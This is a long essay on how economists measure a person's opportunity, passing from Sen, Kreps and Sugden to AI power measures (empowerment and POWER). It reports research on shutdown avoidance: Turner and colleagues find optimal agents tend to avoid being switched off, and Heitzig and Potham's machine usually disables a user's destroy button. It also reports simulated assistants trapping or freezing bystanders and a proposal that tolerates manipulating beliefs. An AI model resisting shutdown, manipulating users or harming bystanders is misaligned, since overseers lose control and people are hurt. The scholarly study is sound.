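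The economist Amartya Sen objected to the axiom that ranks all single-option sets equally. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office. The axiom treats being allowed only to walk the same as being allowed only to hop home on one leg, because he has no choice in either case. Sen found it absurd to say that he was equally free in both. One could answer that the axiom concerns how much choice he has, not how much that choice is worth to him. The amount of choice can be measured coherently, but few citizens would judge a policy by it alone.

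Counting also fails when goods are finely divisible, because a shopper with any money can then afford infinitely many combinations of them. For such cases, Pattanaik and Xu proposed further axioms, which allow economists to compare sets by volume. Suppose a shopper has $10, and apples and pears cost $1 each. On a graph, the combinations she can afford fill a triangle with an area of ½ × 10 × 10 = 50. If apples go up to $2 and pears come down to 50 cents, the area is ½ × 5 × 20, which is still 50. By this measure she has as much opportunity as before, even if she eats only apples and can now buy half as many.

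### Allowing for a change of taste

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts from a person's preferences between menus, or sets of options. She thinks a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and she may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps shows that, under a further consistency condition, she chooses between menus as if she were unsure what she will want later.

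Suppose a worker must vote for a trolley before she knows whether she will be in her after-lunch mood or her hungrier late-afternoon mood. The table shows how much she would enjoy each snack.

| | After-lunch mood | Late-afternoon mood |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 10 | 6 |
| Red or green apple | 8 | 4 |
| Mars bar | 2 | 10 |

For each mood, take the best snack on the trolley, then average over the moods. In symbols, the value of a menu *A* is

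*V*(*A*) = Σ *πₛ* × max *uₛ*(*x*),

where *πₛ* is the probability of mood *s*, *uₛ*(*x*) is her enjoyment of snack *x* in that mood, and the maximum is over the snacks in *A*. If the moods are equally likely, the mixed trolley is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 and the fruit trolley ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. The mixed trolley now ranks higher. Green apples add nothing to the fruit trolley, because she would take a banana in either mood, so near-duplicates no longer inflate the score. (POWER, a measure from AI research, similarly averages the best result an agent could obtain over many possible goals.)

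The ranking depends on the probability of each mood. If the after-lunch mood has probability *p*, the mixed trolley is worth 10 − 2*p* and the fruit trolley 6 + 4*p*, so the fruit trolley is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

The worker's votes don't reveal those probabilities. Sadowski (2009) explains in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that models like Kreps's can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which tastes she will have. Suppose she gave the late-afternoon mood a probability of only a quarter, but every number in its column were three times as large. The mixed trolley would score 13.5 and the fruit trolley 12. Every trolley would score one and a half times as much as before, so she would vote the same way. An economist therefore can't tell from her votes whether she expects to be hungry often or cares especially about what she eats when she is hungry. Sadowski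 gets round this by observing how a person's choice of menu changes with outside information. But an economist who gives both moods equal weight is making a judgement about her that her votes don't support.

In Kreps's model, an extra option can never make a person worse off, so the model cannot represent the worker who wants the Mars bars gone. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends the model so that a person can sometimes prefer to commit herself to fewer options.

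Sugden's more basic reason not to rely on such models is that they require a consistent ranking for each possible taste, and he doubts that people's tastes are so orderly. His *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005) describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying sound. They asked each person whether she would listen again for a sum formed from the first three digits of her social security number, and then how much she would need to be paid. People with numbers above the median asked for 60 percent more than the rest, although they knew where the sum had come from. An economist who asked these people for the figures in the table might get equally arbitrary answers.

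In the same paper, Sugden imagines buying a cold, sweet drink on a hot day. He normally dislikes sweet drinks, and wouldn't have bought this one if the shop had put it on a lower shelf. He still values being able to satisfy such desires as he feels them, and he holds this view on reflection even though the desires come and go. That is a good reason to want shops to stock the drink, but it doesn't give an economist a stable measure of the drink's worth to him to compare with that of another option the shop would have to drop.

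### Whose preferences count?

In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden proposed measuring a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, instead of the preferences she happens to have. He pursued the same problem in *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998). This approach requires deciding which preferences to include, since somebody could conceivably want anything. In 1982, Sugden and Peter Jones had suggested including those that a reasonable person might have in her position. They called an option "significant" if at least one such person would prefer it to every other option in the set.

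One can then rank the trolleys by counting only the significant options. If the two moods in the table are the only reasonable preferences, both snacks on the mixed trolley are significant, but bananas are the only significant option on the fruit trolley, so the mixed trolley ranks higher by two to one. If some reasonable people like red apples best and others like green apples best, all three kinds of fruit are significant, and the fruit trolley ranks higher by three to two. These people don't have to work at the firm or even exist, as long as the economist considers their taste reasonable. Sugden conceded that he needed "contestable ideas" to make this judgement.

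The economist James Foster suggested a more cautious test. It ranks one menu at least as high as another if, under every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best. This test needs no probabilities, and it ranks the mixed trolley above a trolley of green apples alone, although neither contains the other. But without probabilities to weight the preferences, it can't rank the firm's two trolleys, because the fruit trolley is better for the after-lunch mood and the mixed trolley is better for the late-afternoon one.

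Jones and Sugden also showed that three reasonable principles conflict. The principles are that all single-option menus offer equal freedom, that adding a significant option increases freedom, and that adding an insignificant one makes no difference. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a fresh apple to a rotten one. Adding a fresh apple to a menu with only a rotten one increases freedom, but adding a rotten apple to a menu with only a fresh one makes no difference. The pair therefore offers more freedom than the rotten apple alone and the same freedom as the fresh apple alone. This means the fresh apple alone offers more freedom than the rotten apple alone, which contradicts the first principle.

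The conflict arises because people value choice for different reasons. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that making choices develops a person's character. According to Barberà and colleagues, Sugden argued that this view doesn't fit the principle that adding a significant option always increases freedom. If a worker finds it hard to choose among three snacks and the firm adds a fourth that is obviously better, she can have a better snack but gets less practice at choosing. An economist therefore can't measure how much opportunity she has until somebody decides what the opportunity is for.

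### Can anyone measure opportunity?

By 2003 Sugden had concluded that the value of opportunity can't be measured, and he said so in the subtitle of *Opportunity as a space for individuality*. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, sets out the part of the argument that applies even to a simple count of options. Nobody can count a person's options without first deciding where one ends and the next begins. That decision requires a view about which differences matter, which depends on somebody's values. So even a measure that seems to avoid value judgements depends on one made when the options were listed.

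Garnett compares a fridge holding fifty identical cans of Coke with one holding five hundred. The second arguably offers ten times as many options, since a person can take any can and each stands in a different place, though hardly anyone would care. But small differences between similar things can matter a great deal to a collector. An economist who counts identical cans as one option, but red and green apples as two, has decided that color matters and position doesn't. Most people would agree with her, but they would be agreeing on an evaluation.

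In *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage* (2010), Sugden adds that measures based on the contents of an opportunity set miss open-ended opportunity. If the firm let traders bring in whatever they thought would sell, one might bring dates, which nobody had thought to list. An option that nobody has imagined is hard to value in advance. Sugden proposes a conception of opportunity that doesn't require a list. To judge whether a distribution is fair, he would compare people's real incomes, meaning their incomes adjusted for prices. This is more practical, but when some prices rise and others fall, the economist has to decide how much weight to give each good in the adjustment.

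Garnett still defends counting options as one component of a ranking. A government that wants to stay neutral between its citizens' values can't ignore the options it thinks worthless, partly because it may be wrong about them. He answers Sugden's objection by appealing to liberals' reasons for valuing liberty. He also holds that a government need only be neutral about a substantial range of disputes, not all of them. This is a reasonable defence of a rough measure, since a government can ignore where the cans stand in the fridge without taking sides in any serious disagreement. But accepting it means conceding Sugden's main point, because the count then depends on liberal values.

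The political theorist Joseph Fishkin reached a similar conclusion about children's opportunities. Valvassori Bolgè (2025), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Pluralism*, describes Fishkin's argument that no common scale can rank these opportunities, because they are valuable for different reasons and also shape what the children come to want. Fishkin imagines a society in which every good job depends on a single test at eighteen. It would be easy to say which schooling was better in that society because everyone would need the same thing, so opportunity is easier to measure when people have fewer different ways to live.

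Valvassori Bolgè replies with a model in which preferences are uncertain and depend on schooling. It values each person's options by the expected enjoyment of the best one, much as in the trolley example. With this model, an economist can allow for changing tastes and still put a number on a person's options. But it assumes that enjoyment under different tastes can be measured on one scale, which Fishkin denies.

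### Opening a border

An economy can only pass or fail Sugden's market test, SIOC, but in 2021 he sketched an extension that ranks some economies above others without scoring each person's options. He takes the trades that a group could carry out with what its members own, and keeps those that are either open to every member or dominated for at least one member, who could already do better. These trades make up the group's interactive opportunity set. Interactive opportunity increases if groups' sets expand.

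Sugden gives the example of two economies separated by a complete barrier. Suppose a pear costs one apple in the country where Ann has apples and Ben has pears, and three apples in the country where Dora has apples and Ed has pears. The governments remove the barrier, and the price in both countries settles at two apples. Ben now gets more for his pears and Dora pays less for hers, but the opportunity sets of Ann and Ed have shrunk. Ann's ten apples buy five pears instead of ten, and Ed gets two apples for a pear instead of three.

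Interactive opportunity has still increased. Ben and Dora can now swap one pear for two apples, which they couldn't do before the border opened, and these terms are better than either could get at home. Ann and Ben's old swap of one apple for one pear also stays in their interactive set, because it is now dominated for Ben, who can get two apples for his pear. The same holds for every group. The combined market is a competitive equilibrium and therefore satisfies SIOC, so each group's set is as large as its members' holdings allow.

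Sugden makes a value judgement in how he treats dominated trades. Ann can no longer buy pears cheaply, but he doesn't count this as a loss of interactive opportunity, because Ben sold at that price only while he had no better offer. This is a reasonable principle for a defender of markets, but Sugden has to persuade Ann as well as Ben. He can tell her that she benefits when other people's markets open, but this may not persuade her if she has only apples to sell.

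The extension also relies on containment, but between the sets of trades open to groups. It ranks a competitive market above an economy that blocks some trades, given the same initial holdings. But one reform might open the border and require licences for fruit sellers, while another abolished licences and kept the border closed. If each allowed trades that the other blocked, the extension would not rank them.

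### Keeping what people chose

Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, offers a rule that gives Ann some protection. A reform is admissible if everyone can still choose what they chose before it and the new arrangement satisfies SIOC. Opening the border fails the first condition unless the governments redistribute some of the gains.

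Suppose Ann used to buy four pears from Ben, and Dora used to buy two from Ed. Under Crettez's transfers, each person receives the change in the value of their old trade caused by the change in prices. This is the sum of [*p*(*g*) − *p*₀(*g*)] × *q*(*g*) over all goods, where *q*(*g*) is the amount of good *g* that the person gained in the old trade, *p*(*g*) is its new price and *p*₀(*g*) is its old price. If the sum is negative, the person pays that amount. Apples serve as money here, so only the price of pears changes.

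| | Old trade | Change in the price of a pear | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bought 4 pears | Up 1 apple | Receives 4 apples |
| Ben | Sold 4 pears | Up 1 apple | Pays 4 apples |
| Dora | Bought 2 pears | Down 1 apple | Pays 2 apples |
| Ed | Sold 2 pears | Down 1 apple | Receives 2 apples |

The transfers add up to zero within each country, because whenever one resident bought a pear, another resident had sold it. Ann now has fourteen apples. If the price is still two apples a pear after the transfers, she can spend eight apples on four pears and have six left, as before. She can also keep all fourteen apples, which she couldn't do before the border opened.

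However, Ann can no longer have eight pears and two apples, so her new set still doesn't contain her old one. She could have bought that combination before the reform, and Crettez accepts its loss on the ground that people should take responsibility for the options they passed up.

Crettez's rule brings people's actual choices back into the ranking, which is awkward for a theory designed for people whose choices depend on context. Sugden valued the options Ann passed up because she might want them another day. If she bought four pears only because the stall had put its apples at the front that morning, the rule guarantees that she can still buy four, but not that she can still afford eight.

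## How do AI measures of power count a person's options?

AI researchers use option-based measures to calculate how much a person or machine can bring about, based on the outcomes within reach rather than one known goal. Some wanted to give a robot a goal when nobody had set it a task. Others suspected that capable machines would gather power whatever their task was, and had to define power before they could prove anything about it. Recently, researchers have also used these measures to build assistants that try to widen a user's options without working out what the user wants. The two best-known measures are empowerment and POWER.

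### Influence in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment, the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about its later state. Suppose a worker uses a vending machine with four buttons, each of which delivers a different snack. Seeing which button she presses narrows the possible snacks from four to one. One bit of information halves the possibilities, so her choice of button carries 2 bits.

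In symbols, the empowerment of a state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′) = max [*H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)].

Here *A* is the agent's next action or series of actions, and *S*′ is its state a fixed number of steps later. *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the information *A* carries about *S*′. *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the later state, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over the probabilities *p* of the possible states, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over every way the agent could assign probabilities to its actions. At the vending machine, the button determines the snack, so *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is zero. *H*(*S*′) is largest when the worker presses each button a quarter of the time, which gives −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. A fifth button would raise this to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

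*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani, stresses that the measure covers only potential influence, which an agent need never use. A worker who buys an apple every day has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as a colleague who varies her order. Sugden's opportunity set similarly includes options that a person never chooses.

Empowerment also depends on how reliably a person's choices determine what she gets. If a snack machine has two buttons and each delivers the wrong snack one time in ten, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If the machine ignores the buttons and drops a snack at random, she might still get any of the snacks, but her empowerment is zero because her choice doesn't affect which one she gets.

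### The best result for every goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from a different idea, that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. POWER is the average value an optimal agent could obtain from a state over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)].

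*V*(*s*, *R*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. Later rewards count for less: a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γᵗ*, where the discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

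Suppose the worker stays with her snack for good after pressing a button. If the best snack is worth *M* at every later step, then *V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*) = *γM* + *γ*²*M* + …, which adds up to *γM*/(1 − *γ*). The fraction at the front of the POWER formula cancels everything except *M*, so POWER is the average value of the best available snack. If the value of each snack is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all four fall below some number *x* is *x*⁴, and the average value of the best snack is 1 − ∫*x*⁴ d*x* = 1 − 1/5 = 4/5. With *n* snacks, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1).

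| Snacks she can get for certain | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 5/6 |

Each extra snack adds less than the one before. Empowerment can grow without limit, but POWER can't exceed the average value of the best thing in the world.

Turner and colleagues studied whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, and proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A machine can usually reach many outcomes if it stays on but only one if it is switched off, so the best policy for most goals avoids being switched off. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to stay away from the ghosts, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score. The theorems cover optimal agents in simple, fully visible worlds. Turner and colleagues treat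 a machine's growing power as a danger to people, whereas the researchers who build assistants try to increase a person's power.

Choosing the path with more POWER isn't always better, even for an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the second path is the better choice for two-thirds of goals. The first path keeps more outcomes open, but it is a detour for an agent that already knows its goal.

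### Counting and averaging again

Neither Turner and colleagues nor the four recent papers on assistants discussed below cite Sugden, so the comparison with his work is one of formal structure, but it is close. When every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so it ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does. On the snack trolleys, red apples and Mars bars give 1 bit, while red apples, green apples and bananas give 1.58 bits. Adding a third kind of apple to the second trolley would raise its figure to 2 bits.

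POWER looks more like Kreps's average over possible future tastes, but how much a green apple adds to a red one depends on the probability distribution chosen for the rewards. If the value of each snack is independent of the others, the mixed trolley has a POWER of 2/3 and the fruit trolley 3/4, so the ranking matches a count of the snacks. If red and green apples are always worth the same, the second kind of apple adds nothing and the trolleys tie at 2/3. If the only possible reward functions are the after-lunch and late-afternoon moods, each with a probability of one half, the mixed trolley has a POWER of 9 and the fruit trolley 8, the same as under Kreps's formula.

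Turner and colleagues try to avoid depending on one distribution. They take any reward function, consider all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states, and ask which state has more POWER in most of the shuffles. Suppose only one of the four snacks is worth anything. If it is the Mars bar, the mixed trolley has more POWER. If it is the green apple or the banana, the fruit trolley has more, and if it is the red apple, they tie. The fruit trolley therefore ranks higher, by two cases to one.

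This reasoning makes sense for a machine whose goal nobody knows yet. It is much less persuasive as advice to a worker who loves Mars bars, because the vote gives her no more weight than a person who only likes green apples. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice.

Empowerment also has difficulty with options that unfold over time, because it measures influence over only the state after a fixed number of steps. In some worlds, the result alternates as that number grows. The measure can also omit choices made along the way. Suppose one canteen lets the worker combine either of two lunches with either of two desserts, and in another her lunch determines her dessert. If empowerment is measured only at dessert, she has 1 bit in both. POWER can distinguish the two canteens, because someone who cares about both courses can do better in the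 first. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could also distinguish them if it measured influence over the whole sequence of states.

### A board of useless switches

Both measures need someone to write a list of states, which raises Garnett's problem with the cans of Coke. If the list records where each can is in the fridge, a person with a full fridge has a great deal of empowerment that she would never notice.

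Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this worry is justified in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They imagine an assistant that can set up a person's controls in either of two ways. In the first, she has seven switches, and at each of three steps she can flip one of them or leave them all alone. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. She also has four goals, but they are unrelated to the switches and she can't reach any of them. In the second arrangement, the switches do nothing, but she can reach whichever goal she likes at the first, second or third step, or never. That allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximizes her empowerment chooses the first arrangement.

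The researchers built this example to make empowerment fail, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would go wrong in practice. They also compared empowerment with a score based on reaching goals, using 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, which rules out useless switches. The two scores still ranked roughly one in five pairs of states differently.

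Empowerment also stays the same when a vending machine's labels are wrong. If the apple button always delivers a Mars bar and the Mars bar button always delivers an apple, a person's choice of button carries as much information about what she will get as it would with correct labels. If she wants an apple and keeps pressing the button marked "apple", she will never get one. She would probably learn to press the other button, but with hundreds of mislabelled controls she might not.

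One remedy is to measure what people could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, draw on Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced for delay. Her individual power is then

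*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^*ζ*,

where the sum is over all her possible goals and *ζ* is a number greater than 1, for which they suggest 2. If she can attain any of four goals for certain, this is log₂ 4, the same 2 bits as before. If she has only an even chance of attaining each, it is log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0, the same as for somebody with one certain outcome. The useless switches add nothing to her power, and neither does a machine that delivers the wrong snack.

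The measure now depends on the list of possible goals. To draw up that list, Heitzig and Potham need the sort of "contestable ideas" that Sugden needed to decide which preferences were reasonable. They require the list to cover every state of the world, so that every state is useful for some purpose, and hope to take the rest from what language models have learned about human goals in general. An assistant would then not have to study each user, but this approach would also favor goals that people often write about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximizes this measure can "game" the choice of goals.

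### The return of the rational chooser

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best way to pursue each goal. This is a milder version of the flawless chooser that Infante and colleagues found in *Nudge*. POWER averages how well Joe would do across many possible goals, assuming that each goal is consistent and that he has the skill to achieve it, but it doesn't attribute to him a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

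Turner and colleagues recognize that their definition of POWER assumes too much skill. It implies that you have the power to win the lottery, because some sequence of actions would make you buy the winning ticket. They therefore offer a second version, based on the best plan the agent knows. In their example, an agent faces an astronomical number of actions. Most of them lead to one of three outcomes, and two further outcomes each require one particular action that the agent would almost never find by trial and error. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 if it can reach all five. The agent gains power by learning, although the world hasn't changed. A customer gains power in the same way when an insurer prints the important clauses in large type.

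Heitzig and Potham build human mistakes into their measure, so adding options can reduce a person's measured power. Suppose a worker at a vending machine is eleven times as likely to press the button for the snack she wants as any particular wrong button. With *k* buttons, she gets what she wants with probability 11/(10 + *k*).

| Buttons | Chance of getting the snack she wants | Individual power | Empowerment if she makes no mistakes |
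|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 1.30 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 1.60 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 40 | 22% | 0.95 bits | 5.32 bits |

By their formula, ten buttons are best for her, whereas an assistant that maximized empowerment would keep adding buttons forever. Their formula seems a clear improvement, but it assumes that every new button makes a mistake more likely. A machine that sorted its snacks into sensible groups might offer forty without confusing anyone, and the experiments on choice overload found that longer menus did no harm on average.

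The model also requires the worker to have a goal before she presses a button, since otherwise nobody could say which button was wrong. Joe, however, takes whatever is at the front and doesn't consider it a mistake. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing people's actual goals, partly because those goals change and can't be identified from behaviour. This is close to Sugden's starting point. But predicting what Joe would do if he wanted fruit doesn't help much when what he wants depends on where the fruit is.

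### Helping without asking what for

A goal-free measure appeals to people who build assistants because inferring what a user wants is hard and a wrong guess can do damage. Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an assistant should try to raise the human's empowerment. As a stand-in, they used the variety of final states a person could reach, because empowerment is very hard to calculate in a large world. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues found a method that works in larger settings. It uses effective empowerment, which is the information a person's actions carry when the person behaves normally, so there is no need to search for a maximum. These studies mostly used grid worlds and simple video games.

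In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. They reason that a programmer writing routine code has little influence over what comes next, because it is predictable. If the assistant finishes the routine part and then stops, the programmer reaches the next real decision sooner.

To train such an assistant, the researchers take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and use a language model to estimate how likely each following word or symbol is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and the next four symbols have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.5. The running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.83 and then 0.42, so the assistant should suggest three symbols and leave the fourth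 to the programmer. The method needs no ratings from users, and it needed little human input of any kind, because another language model, Gemma, generated the training material by attempting solutions to 4,138 programming problems.

The researchers first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with Gemma again standing in for the human. Their training raised this simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent over standard training, nearly tripling it.

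They then recruited 18 people, each of whom worked on one of two Python problems. Participants spent 25 minutes without help and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was the specially trained model, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, up to 20 tokens |
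|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

If people had no preference between the assistants, a result at least this favorable to the trained one would occur about 1.5 percent of the time. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

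This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can be more useful by doing less. It is weaker evidence about options, because the researchers never measured what participants could do. Their training uses predictability as a substitute for empowerment, and the two are linked mathematically only by an approximate upper limit. Participants may simply have liked being interrupted less often. Competition problems are also short and have a definite right answer, whereas people writing their own programs decide what those programs should do. Still, an assistant that stops when a decision is needed fits Sugden's views better than one that guesses the decision and continues.

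### Who else is in the room?

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in simulated five-by-five grids, each containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal, which then reappears somewhere else. The assistant learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment, estimated from how much the user's next move affects where they will be three steps later. Its training ignores the bystander's options.

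The researchers count a bystander as disempowered if they end up with less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that moved at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. For comparison, they also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
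|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The losses had different causes. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because letting them out did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant trained on empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has less to gain from stopping them.

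The researchers count any loss to a bystander as harm, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50 percent. The figures for empowerment show that unintended harm is common and that an assistant with more abilities isn't always worse, but they don't show that empowerment harms bystanders on balance. The comparison between the two columns is firmer. Once assistants could move any box, those trained to empower the user harmed bystanders far less often than those trained to infer a goal.

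Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, using 110 other layouts where players had to pick up a key before they could score. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher rate than in the first experiment, so the layout evidently matters a good deal. Maximizing the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user scored fewer points.

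Sugden accepts that a baker's opportunities shrink when customers prefer a new shop. But those customers chose a better offer, and the baker can respond with a better one. The bystander loses options because a machine is in the way, and cannot bargain with it. Sugden's market test, SIOC, starts from what people own, and nobody in the grid owns the corridor. The researchers gave both people equal weight and admit that there is "no ground truth" about whom to favor. A rule about who may block whom has to come from outside the measure.

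### A planner for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham propose such a rule. Their machine combines the power of everyone it affects into one total,

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

where the sum is over people, *I* is each person's individual power, and *ξ* is a positive number that sets how much the machine cares about inequality. Take *ξ* = 1 and two people. If each has 1 bit, the total is −log₂ (½ + ½) = 0. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, it is −log₂ (1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. The machine prefers the equal arrangement, although it contains only half as many bits. No gain to the first person, however large, could make up for the second person's last bit.

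The machine also accounts for how power changes over time and how uncertain that power is, then favors actions that lead to a higher overall score. It doesn't always take the highest-scoring action, because the measure could be wrong in ways that an all-out maximizer would exploit. In the simplified situations that Heitzig and Potham analyze, the machine would usually divide resources equally. If it took orders from someone who made mistakes one time in ten, it might ask once for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

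Such a machine would probably give some of Ann's apples to Carl, who has no fruit and whom SIOC doesn't help. But Sugden would ask who had authorized it. The machine compares people's power on one scale and moves resources to maximize the total, as Buchanan's benevolent despot does. Ann's agreement matters to the calculation only if it affects somebody's power.

A machine that serves only one person is harder to classify. In some ways it resembles Sugden's financial adviser, who recommends a larger pension without asking what the client will spend it on, but it differs when the person disagrees. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to withhold the means of self-harm from someone it thinks likely to use them, because the harm would reduce that person's later power. This limits what she can do now, even though the machine doesn't claim to know what she wants. Sugden's criterion doesn't require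 this, since he leaves the decision to her.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, listed other possible side effects, including manipulation of people's beliefs and a growing gap in power between people and machines. It argued that these might not be undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased human power as a whole. That defence depends on the measure being right. It also overlooks that people might object to being deceived even if the deception helped them reach more of their goals.

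In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a user who has one button that pauses the machine and another that destroys it. In most versions of the model, the machine leaves the pause button working unless the user is likely to press it too often or depends too heavily on the machine's help. But it usually disables the destroy button, because destroying the machine would permanently deprive the user of its help. Sugden's pensioner can dismiss her adviser at any time, and Sugden would count that among her opportunities.

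## What do these standards say when someone else shapes what a person wants?

A customer will dismiss an adviser only if she wants to, and the adviser may be able to change what she wants. Suppose Vera subscribes to a company that delivers dinner ingredients. Its app offers four weekly plans at $60 each: vegetables, fish, chicken and noodles. The company makes the most profit on noodles, so it promotes them with a recommender, a program that selects what each customer sees. The recommender shows Vera noodle recipes when she is hungriest and adds free samples to her deliveries. The company never lies to her and keeps all four plans on the menu. Within a few months she orders noodles every week and loves them. The table shows how much she would enjoy each plan, out of ten.

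| | Vegetables | Fish | Chicken | Noodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promotion | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| After the promotion | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Each week's screen was a nudge, and together the nudges gave her a new taste that lasts from week to week. The standards differ on whether this was good for her.

| Standard | Result of Vera's switch from vegetables to noodles |
|---|---|
| AJBT standard, by her earlier tastes | Worse off (4 instead of 9) |
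| AJBT standard, by her later tastes | Better off (10 instead of 6) |
| AJBT standard, error-free reading | Unclear, unless one of her tastes was an error |
| Bernheim and Rangel's method | Vegetables and noodles unranked |
| Hausman's rules of thumb | Worse off, if noodles are less healthy |
| Individual Opportunity Criterion | No change |
| SIOC | No change |
| Empowerment | 2 bits before and after |
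| POWER | 4/5 before and after |

The AJBT standard gives opposite answers depending on when someone asks Vera. The error-free reading doesn't help, because she knew what she was ordering and never acted against her own judgement. Bernheim and Rangel would count both her earlier and later choices for the same reason. She used to choose vegetables over noodles and now chooses noodles over vegetables, so they can't rank the two. Hausman could object that noodles are bad for most people's health, but if they were as healthy as the vegetables, his rules would give him no reason to object.

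Vera can still get the same four plans at the same price, so her opportunity set hasn't changed. SIOC depends on what people own and which trades are open to them, so the economy gets the same result as before, provided the company can supply the extra noodles. Her choice of plan still carries 2 bits of information about what she will eat. POWER averages over many possible goals, so changing her actual goal doesn't affect it.

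An assistant that maximizes Vera's empowerment therefore has no incentive to change her taste, which makes it safer in one respect than one that maximizes her satisfaction. But it also has no incentive to avoid changing her taste as a side effect. Under Kreps's average over future tastes, the promotion counts as an improvement, because the best plan on the menu used to be worth 9 to her and is now worth 10.

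### Approval that comes from the influence

Sunstein worries, with Orwell in mind, that a nudge can cause people to approve of it. He discusses this mainly for people like Mary and Thomas, who had no clear preference beforehand, but he also describes Jonathan, who did. Jonathan likes talking on his phone while driving, until vivid warnings persuade him to stop. Afterwards he is glad, and can't imagine why anyone would do something so dangerous.

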